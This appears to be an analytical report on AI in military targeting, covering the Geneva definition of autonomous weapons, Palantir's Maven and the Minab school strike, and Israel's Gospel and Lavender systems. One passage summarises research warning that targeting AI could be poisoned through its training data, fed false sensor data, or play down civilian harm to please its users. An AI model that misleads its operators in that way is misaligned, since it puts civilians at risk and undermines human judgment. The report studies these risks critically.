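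Paragraph 25 prohibits nothing by itself. Pakistan's delegate made this point on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript. The paragraph sets the scope, and the prohibitions and other requirements come later in the text. One requirement is that people exercise "control and human judgment" over the systems that fit the definition. OhmyNews describes a dispute over the order of those words. Egypt objected that putting control first would let a state claim compliance merely by fitting a safety device. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted control first and got it. Ireland and Norway secured an added sentence saying that people must judge what measures the law of war requires, however they exercise control.

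### "Operating together"

The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. EJIL: Talk! explains that this phrase included a component only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The data are useful, but the battery can fire without them, so the station is not part of the weapon.

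The United Nations transcript of 31 August shows that three governments had different concerns about the phrase. The American delegate said that it "really doesn't work for us" and wanted wording that made clear that the whole system, not any single component, identifies and engages targets. Israel feared that the phrase would extend the definition to outside sources of information that weapons often rely on. Russia would accept either keeping or replacing it, as long as the definition covered weapons whose sensors, command equipment and munitions are in separate places.

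The adopted phrase, "operating together", may have made Israel's problem worse. In den Bosch told delegates that it meant the same as the old phrase but was less contentious, which Sari doubts. In a networked force, a sensor may find a possible target, another part of the network may validate it and a third may attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. All these parts operate together, though few are necessary to any particular weapon. EJIL: Talk! concludes that people may be unable to determine in advance which combination counts as the autonomous weapon.

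This could matter for legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. Sari argues that a sensor or an analysis program might need such a review simply because it could supply information to an autonomous weapon. That reading seems too broad because, grammatically, the combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, and a camera on its own is not. But once an engineer connects the camera to a weapon that acts on its output, the wording gives a reviewer good reason to examine both.

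### Why "identify" mattered

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group's provisional text in November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. A weapon that selected and engaged targets therefore qualified even if it did not identify them. The group reworked this part of the text at its September 2025 session. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates at that session also discussed new Red Cross wording on the weapons' critical functions. By December the group had removed the "and/or", so a system had to identify, select and engage a target to qualify.

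Norway called this "a big concession", according to the United Nations transcript. It had accepted the change because the December draft also specified that a weapon could still qualify if an operator had set its target parameters. Italy, by contrast, wanted the definition to require autonomy in all three functions.

However, a weapon that performs only two of the functions might fall outside the definition. For example, a munition might attack the first hot, moving object it detects within a certain area. It selects and engages a target, but its owner could argue that it never identifies one because it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. In another case, analysts might identify 40 vehicles as hostile and load their positions into a weapon, which then chooses which ones to hit. The weapon performs only two functions because people have already identified the targets.

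The opening sentence does not define "identify", and how many weapons it covers depends on what the word means. If matching sensor data to a target profile is enough, the hot-object munition does identify its targets, and the definition covers nearly all autonomous weapons. If identifying means establishing what an object is, the definition excludes many crude weapons. The broader reading is more sensible, because the narrow one would reward a manufacturer for building a less discriminating weapon. Norway's delegate made a similar argument against South Africa's proposal to write "positively identify" into the sentence, saying that a weapon that can't identify its targets reliably is all the more reason for concern.

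The phrase "operating together" also closes part of the gap, since one component can identify the target while another engages it. It does not resolve the case of the 40 vehicles, where people identified the targets. Whether that weapon falls outside the definition depends on what counts as a human choice of target, which delegates argued about for most of the final week.

### Lethality and capability

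The December draft mentioned lethality only in the term it was defining. Russia wanted the opening sentence to require "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". China wanted to specify that these weapons are designed to kill people. In the same United Nations transcript, France and Austria objected that lethality is not a category in the law of war. Norway objected that if the definition depended on the effect of an attack, nobody could classify a weapon until it had been fired.

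The adopted words, "in a way that results in loss of life", look like the kind of test Norway feared. In den Bosch addressed this concern on 4 September, in a statement recorded by the United Nations before the group adopted the paragraph. He said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A weapon therefore qualifies if it can kill, even if a given attack kills nobody. He added that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals for such a test but had not adopted them. Under this reading, a drone built to destroy radars is lethal if its warhead could kill the people operating them.

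The definition depends on whether a weapon is capable of acting "without intervention". The December draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", which made it clear that a person had to do something while the machine was identifying, selecting or engaging. The adopted text omits that phrase, so a government might now argue that an operator who switches on a weapon, or draws its search area, has intervened. That reading would exclude almost every weapon, since somebody switches each one on. France and Italy, however, both described the covered systems as ones that act without human intervention once activated. Merely supervising a weapon is not intervention either. Because the test is capability, a weapon with an automatic mode is not excluded just because its crew usually leaves that mode off.

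### A formation or a class of targets

Sub-paragraph (a) deals with choices people make before an attack. In the version delegates debated on 31 August, its first sentence kept a system in the definition even if a person designs, programs or otherwise determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Its second sentence excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion was not in the December draft, and Norway considered that it narrowed the definition further.

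In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually describe a group of targets by its characteristics. If "armoured vehicles in this district" counts as a group that people have determined, the definition's second sentence cancels its first, and a munition that searches a wide area and selects its own targets is no longer classed as an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised the same concern, using the example of tanks in general. It proposed the phrase "group of specific targets", so that each object in the group would have to be specific. Austria, Norway, Brazil and Switzerland supported that word order. In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's wording would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" redundant. Russia would not accept the ICRC's wording.

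The group kept the chair's word order, but in den Bosch also recorded how delegates were to understand the sub-paragraph. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he defined a specific group as a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the first sentence applies and the system remains an autonomous weapon. This reading is close to the Pentagon's concept of a specific target group. OhmyNews concludes that the word order could allow indiscriminate killing on a wide scale, with a machine attacking, for example, farm workers whose clothes and tools match a profile of soldiers. That fear is reasonable if one reads only the sub-paragraph, without in den Bosch's explanation.

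Armed men identified in a profile by their clothing are therefore a class, as are tanks of a particular model, and the definition covers a machine that picks targets from either. A column of six tanks that a reconnaissance team has found and reported is a formation, so the definition does not cover a weapon sent against those six. Nor would it cover a weapon sent against the 40 vehicles that analysts marked individually, even though the weapon chooses the order of attack, because people determined every member of the group.

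In den Bosch invited comments after reading this out, and no delegation challenged it in that session. Pakistan had asked for much the same understanding to go on the record. But a chair's statement carries less weight than agreed text. A government that later wants to exclude a searching munition could rely on the wording of sub-paragraph (a) and treat the statement as one ambassador's opinion.

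### What the text implies for three kinds of system

Software that recommends targets can't engage them, so it falls outside the definition as long as a person decides whether to attack. SIPRI reached the same conclusion about an earlier version of the text. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a vision program that draws an operator's attention to objects but can't respond to them. This is how the image detector works when it is used for decision support. But if the detector feeds a weapon that fires without anyone's approval, the two together can do all three things.

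An approval step makes classification less certain. A person who studies a proposed target and orders an attack on it has determined the specific target, but it is less clear that someone who accepts a machine's proposal within seconds has done so. Pakistan preferred an earlier draft in which personnel "chooses" the target, but that verb would raise the same question. The definition sets no minimum standard of review, so a state could count any approval as a human determination. Paragraph 25 therefore offers little support to critics of target nomination, who would have to rely on the law of war and any rules states adopt about judgment.

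The definition also excludes a drone locked on to a target that a person chose, even if the drone steers itself or loses its radio link on the way. According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate said that the text does not cover a system when a human does the targeting. The argument for exclusion is much weaker if the drone can abandon a lost target and look for another vehicle that resembles it, because it can then identify and select targets itself.

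Brazil pointed to a gap that remains even when a weapon stays locked on its target. An operator may assign a specific target to a loitering munition that then waits hours or days before attacking, and by then the target may be parked beside a school. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the proposal, and Norway thought it sounded promising. The chair's statement of 4 September did not address waiting time. Under the wording debated in August, neither a missile that reaches a chosen lorry in 30 seconds nor a munition that circles above it for a day counts as an autonomous weapon.

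A close-in defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles meets the definition. Its crew sets the kind of object it may shoot at, for instance by speed and direction, and the gun selects the particular missile, so the crew has chosen a class of targets rather than a formation. In den Bosch's reading, the gun's capability to kill matters, even though shooting down a missile causes no loss of life because nobody is aboard. A gun that can destroy an aircraft can kill its pilot.

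Norway acknowledged that some delegations wanted to keep close-in guns and certain fire-and-forget munitions out of the definition, but it saw no harm in including them because they raise no particular concern about human judgment. China argued more generally that the talks should leave out weapons that have existed for a long time. Sub-paragraph (c), as delegates debated it, lets states include or exclude types of system later, so they could still exempt such guns by name. Türkiye stated for the record, according to the United Nations transcript, that another paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised. The Geneva text therefore has no separate category for pre-approved defence, and governments that want to keep these guns have to argue that the rules on autonomous weapons permit them.

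### Agreement on words or on meaning

Sari asks in the title of an article whether Geneva produced consensus without agreement, and EJIL: Talk! calls the definition a mixed success that leaves key questions unresolved. The outcomes for the main participants partly support this. The United States had "functionally integrated" removed, a reference to loss of life added and "humans" changed to "human being", but it failed to remove the words about target characteristics. Russia also got the reference to loss of life it wanted, but it had wanted to exclude attacks that damage only infrastructure. The chair's reading includes those attacks whenever the weapon could have killed someone.

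Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. The group then added the phrase about loss of life. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had also found the draft workable in August, though it worried that the text could be read restrictively. After the adoption, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that the work of three years "has been substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

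The document list kept by UNODA (2026) confirms that there were late changes, with new suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 dated 31 August and a revised draft of the whole report dated 3 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another transcript, records Austria's complaint a week after the adoption that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The charge of dilution is weaker for the definition alone. The reference to loss of life narrows the definition on paper, but the capability test reverses most of that narrowing, and "operating together" probably widens the definition.

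States agreed on the central case, a weapon that is given a description of its targets and finds and attacks them itself. The August transcript records no delegation proposing to leave that weapon out altogether. States agreed less on networks, long waits and hasty approvals. Norway's delegate described the relation between the two sentences of sub-paragraph (a) as "constructive ambiguity", to be dealt with later.

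Governments agreed on a definition but came no closer to agreeing on what to do about the weapons it describes. In the preparatory meeting that followed, Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could have advantages under the law of war. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

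### Two more years

The experts' report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse the group's elements and decide how the work should continue. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

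The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. States still lack a protocol with specific prohibitions and restrictions.

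Governments that lose patience could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did in the 1990s when its talks on landmines stalled. They could then write their own definition, but it would bind only the states that joined. Within the convention, paragraph 25 can still be revised. Norway said in August that the group should lean towards a broad definition, because it would be easier to narrow later than to widen.

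## Maven Smart System: from image analysis to proposed targets

The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva definition both deal with weapons, so they largely don't apply to software that only recommends targets. The US military's flagship software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds. It grew out of a project to label drone video. Over nine years, its role in the targeting cycle moved from intelligence analysis towards the strike itself, and on 28 February 2026 US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

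### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The military's drones had recorded more video over Iraq and Afghanistan than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite-imaging company, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures. Computer-vision models could provide decision support by doing the first pass, counting vehicles or people and flagging objects of interest.

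Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it. The name "Maven" now covers both the Pentagon programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images, and the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the models' output alongside other data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that before such technology people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

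Palantir then added functions further along the targeting cycle. Defense One (2026) lists three core functions of today's Maven: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. The Joint Staff, the regional commands and some NATO allies were already using it by then.

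### One detection, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying a missile launcher. A computer-vision model processes the video, and a yellow box appears round the lorry on a user's screen. The same map shows schools, hospitals, friendly forces and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. An analyst then checks the label, which is the first step taken by a human. CSIS notes that the platform makes this check quick. Everything up to this point is decision support, because the analyst has only confirmed what the object is and nobody has proposed attacking it.

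Next, a user selects the lorry as a target. This step moves the process from decision support to target nomination, because a particular object is now a candidate for attack. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person nominates the lorry and the software supplies only its label and position.

Maven can also nominate targets. Defense One reports that it cross-references public and classified information, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases, to identify potential targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, a commercial language model inside the platform, ranks targets by strategic importance. A targeting officer who opens Maven to such a list is reviewing nominations, even if the screen looks the same as when the officer was choosing among yellow boxes.

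US doctrine requires validation at this point, and staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians. In CSIS's account of the demonstrations, the user goes straight to choosing a weapon, so validation depends on the people and procedures around the software. Software may also influence validation, since Military Times reports that the language model drafts legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who starts from such a draft can still reject the target, but has to find the arguments against it elsewhere.

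An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could carry out the attack. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike from the same interface. Finally, someone has to release the weapon. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports an example that a Palantir representative gave Janes, the defence-intelligence publisher. The platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

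The lorry has therefore passed through six human acts:

1. An analyst confirms the label.
2. A user selects the lorry as a target, or accepts it from a list.
3. Reviewers validate it.
4. A user chooses the weapon.
5. Someone with authority orders the strike.
6. A pilot releases the missile.

Each of these is a chance to stop, but they are less independent than they appear, because everyone on a single platform is looking at the same picture. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". That was slow, but it meant that several people handled each detection, and one of them might have noticed something odd.

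The customer decides how many of the six acts remain. Rozouvan reports that a force can automate parts of Palantir's platform to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, said the system could adapt to whatever extent a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Under the US definitions, a weapon connected this way would be semi-autonomous as long as the approval amounts to an operator selecting the target. If a force also removed the approval, the platform and the weapon together would be an autonomous weapon system, even if the image detector were the same one that drew the yellow box.

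### Speed, staffing and accuracy

Published figures on Maven come from exercises, a war and unnamed officials, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Date and conditions | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | About 20 people matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 | Exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023–24, compared with the time-critical targeting cell of the Iraq war (CSIS) | No newer staffing comparison |
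| Targets struck | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | First day of the Iran war, 28 February 2026 (CSIS) | About 2,000 in 96 hours, in the same war |
| Targeting speed | Ten times faster with computer vision, and a further five times with language models | An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (CSIS) | None |
| Detection accuracy | Roughly 60 per cent | Defense Department data, as reported in March 2026 (Military Times) | None |

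The staffing figure is the most quoted and the easiest to read too much into. It comes from exercises, where a wrong target harms nobody, and it measures how much work a cell could do rather than how many of its targets were correct. CSIS writes that the platform has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, but no comparable measurement has replaced the figure.

Targeting has been faster in the war than in the exercises. CSIS calls the number of targets hit on the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. Some of that increase is probably due to preparation, because forces can strike a stock of prepared targets much faster than they can find new ones, with or without AI. If US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and about 2,000 in the first four, they averaged at most about 330 a day over the next three days, a third of the opening rate.

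The accuracy figure means little without the conditions under which it was measured, because detection depends on the type of object, the sensor, the weather and how well the enemy hides. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting on his drones catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In a targeting cell, labeling buses as tanks is far more dangerous than missing half the tanks in a wood, and a single percentage doesn't show which error is more common.

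### What US forces used it for in Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March 2026 that his forces were using "a variety" of AI tools to sift data in the war. He said that people always make the final decision on whether to engage. He did not name the tools, but Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says Maven was almost certainly the main one. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that US officials also confirmed that AI had helped analysts identify potential targets.

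The Washington Post went further, reporting that Maven generated and prioritised targets. According to Military Times, it produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. If these reports are right, Maven worked as a target nomination system in Iran, at least for part of the campaign. Official statements are compatible with this, since a person can make the final decision on a target that software proposed. They don't show how many of the 1,000 targets originated with the software and how many had been in military files for years.

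### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International established from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

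In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and had failed to update their targeting databases or confirm that the building was a military objective. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes its conclusion that this "went beyond mere negligence" and made the strike indiscriminate, and so a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. These conclusions do not depend on whether a person or a program first proposed the building as a target. The mission is not a court, and the State Department rejected its findings.

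The Pentagon's own investigation began in March and was still unpublished in late October. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still going on. The publicly known findings therefore come from unnamed officials, mostly through Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises Bloomberg's account.

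In that account, the error began with an outdated database entry. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence in its military classification stayed high. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

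According to officials, some military personnel expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators found that over-reliance on AI was among the causes. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because staff apparently trusted the software to perform a check it was not performing, rather than accepting a wrong answer from it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

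The claim that Maven proposed the school as a target is still an allegation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But it also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The assessment of inadequate supervision is hard to reconcile with later reports of repeated reviews, unless the reviews were cursory. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and no public document contains an answer.

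No available evidence supports the claim that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thought the strike almost certainly used coordinates that people had supplied. If he is right, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects did not affect the outcome, because the location came from a file. Maven's role was target nomination if it put the site on the target list, or decision support if people did. In either case, it did not act as an autonomous weapon, because people approved the target and a crew launched the missile.

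The human reviews failed because, according to the officials, every reviewer started from the same wrong record, so five reviews gave little more protection than one. A reviewer using a different source might have done better. According to the UN experts, public evidence from before the strike showed murals, school signs and play areas, and the school had its own website.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and review planned targets again before a strike. These changes are sensible, and they use AI to find reasons against striking a target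 as well as for it. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, and reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as clearance, which would repeat the mistake that officials describe at Minab.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, during the Minab investigation, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified, but the 2018 edition is still the latest available to the public. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported on it in June, in a story that NDTV carried.

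A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns that forces must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

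How big a change this would be depends on what "actions" means. An AI system that redirects a drone to take a second look at a lorry has initiated an action, but it is still only decision support. If it puts the lorry on a target list, it is doing target nomination. If it fires unless a monitor stops it, it is part of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop. The phrase covers all three, and the passages that Bloomberg quoted do not make clear which is meant.

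The Pentagon answered that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, although Bloomberg's report contrasted the two, because the statement concerns present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. The statement is also consistent with software nominating targets, since a nomination is not a selection as long as people really decide which candidates to attack. The statement does not specify which operational decisions count as critical.

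The chapter does not authorise any weapon, and a system that initiates attacks would still have to satisfy the Pentagon's directive, including senior review unless an exemption applied. Software that initiates target nominations needs no equivalent approval, so the new doctrine could take effect there first.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without waiting for instructions at each step. In the lorry example, agents could in principle confirm the label, assemble the target folder, estimate the harm to civilians and draft the strike options before a person reviewed any of it. A person would still approve the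 result, so the network would not be an autonomous weapon. But the number of human acts could fall from six to two or three, and the announcement, as Bloomberg reported it, doesn't specify which steps the agents may take alone.

### Is there a gap in the rules?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways say they think software like Maven is not covered by the rules it most needs. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons but not software that recommends targets. In their view, policymakers have tolerated this because they assume that a person who makes the final decision is exercising judgment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways dispute this assumption because a recommendation system determines what the person sees, in what order and with which alternatives, and so shapes the decision before the person makes it. It also produces recommendations faster than anyone can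 check them independently. A fault in the software can then lead to a wrongful strike even though a human remained formally in control.

In one example, analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station. The system offers a munition with a larger blast and a revised estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

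Human control here depends on the software, even though three people deliberate over a real trade-off and the software discloses the larger blast. Every quantity they weigh comes from the software, including the confidence that the target is what it seems. The paper lists ways those quantities could be wrong. An enemy might feed the system false sensor data or corrupt a model's training data. A model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter, or give its users the answers they want, for instance by playing down civilian harm. Researchers have observed these faults in experiments, and the paper claims only that they could plausibly occur in military use.

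Systems that fall outside the directive are still subject to other rules. The law of armed conflict binds whoever orders an attack, whatever software they used. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analyses Minab under that law, and the UN mission reached its finding without needing any rule about AI. Targeting doctrine requires validation and makes commanders responsible for the result. Section 1533 of Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year also sets up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models.

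These rules are weaker than they look because nearly all of them govern the strike rather than the tool. They require a commander to verify a target, but they don't require senior officials to examine a nomination system before forces start using it, as the directive does for many autonomous weapons. The section 1533 framework could fill part of that gap, but according to the authors, the team has yet to develop it. Intelligence vetting is discretionary for most targets, and the administration ended the Pentagon's wider civilian-harm programme in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) explains that this programme called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

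Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose closing the gap by extending the directive to recommendation software. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and people to review every such target carefully at each stage. They also want a readable record of how the system reached its output, and mandatory legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare".

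The Minab case supports some of these proposals better than others. Requiring review at every stage would have changed little because, according to the officials, the reviews took place and all relied on the same record. Mandatory review of the software could have done more if it had covered the data feeding Maven and what users believed the system was checking. Testers could have sampled sites whose use had changed and counted how many Maven still presented as military. The Pentagon could order that test without calling Maven a weapon or rewriting the directive.

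## Gospel and Lavender: when people approve machine-made target lists

At Minab, according to US officials, several people reviewed the target, but all of them relied on the same outdated record. Israeli intelligence officers describe a different failure in Gaza, where they say reviewers hardly examined the targets produced by two systems, Gospel and Lavender. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used both in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to the officers, scores individuals on how likely they are to be militants. The IDF acknowledges using both systems but rejects most of what the officers say about them.

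The officers spoke anonymously to two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Guardian also covered the Lavender claims, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024), so its coverage is not independent confirmation.

### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Before Gospel, the Israeli air force could bomb targets in Gaza faster than intelligence staff could find them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that the army had at times created only 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said an AI-based system in the army's new targeting division generated 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from November 2023, quotes his remarks alongside interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence.

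According to these sources, Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including private homes where suspected militants live. One source from the targeting division said staff worked from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target" and felt superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said somebody looks over each target before an attack but doesn't have to spend long on it.

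Each target file also contained an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. One source said that an order called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed staff to act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer. Whoever issues such an order approves a whole batch of attacks at once, regardless of which buildings are in it.

The IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021. The total does not show how many began as Gospel recommendations.

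### Lavender, from score to strike

The fullest description of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said that the software uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It is trained on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, learns which characteristics they share, and looks for those characteristics in everybody else. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200, writing under a pen name, gives examples of such characteristics for a similar system, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

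Lavender gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Somebody must decide how high a score puts a person on the list, and the officers said that this threshold changed. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. By his account, the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

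Some of those errors may have started in the training data. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they included data from employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such data learns to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious, so it may also flag civilians with no connection to the ministry.

For the first two weeks or so, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Then intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found it about 90 per cent accurate. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because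 the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". This check would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone.

Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. For junior suspects, the army preferred to use unguided bombs. Staff had to estimate the civilian deaths before a strike, but two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant. Sometimes the bomb hit a house the man had already left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there.

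These figures are testimony, and each of them covers less than the headlines suggested:

- The 37,000 are people whom the software marked. The figure does not show how many of them the army approved as targets or killed.
- The 20 seconds describe checks on suspected junior militants in the early part of the war. An officer who defended the practice said that a senior commander was worth an investigator's time and a junior militant was not.
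- The 10 per cent error rate comes from the sample. A sample of several hundred is large enough to put the true rate for that list within about three percentage points, but only at the threshold in use that week. A lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes.

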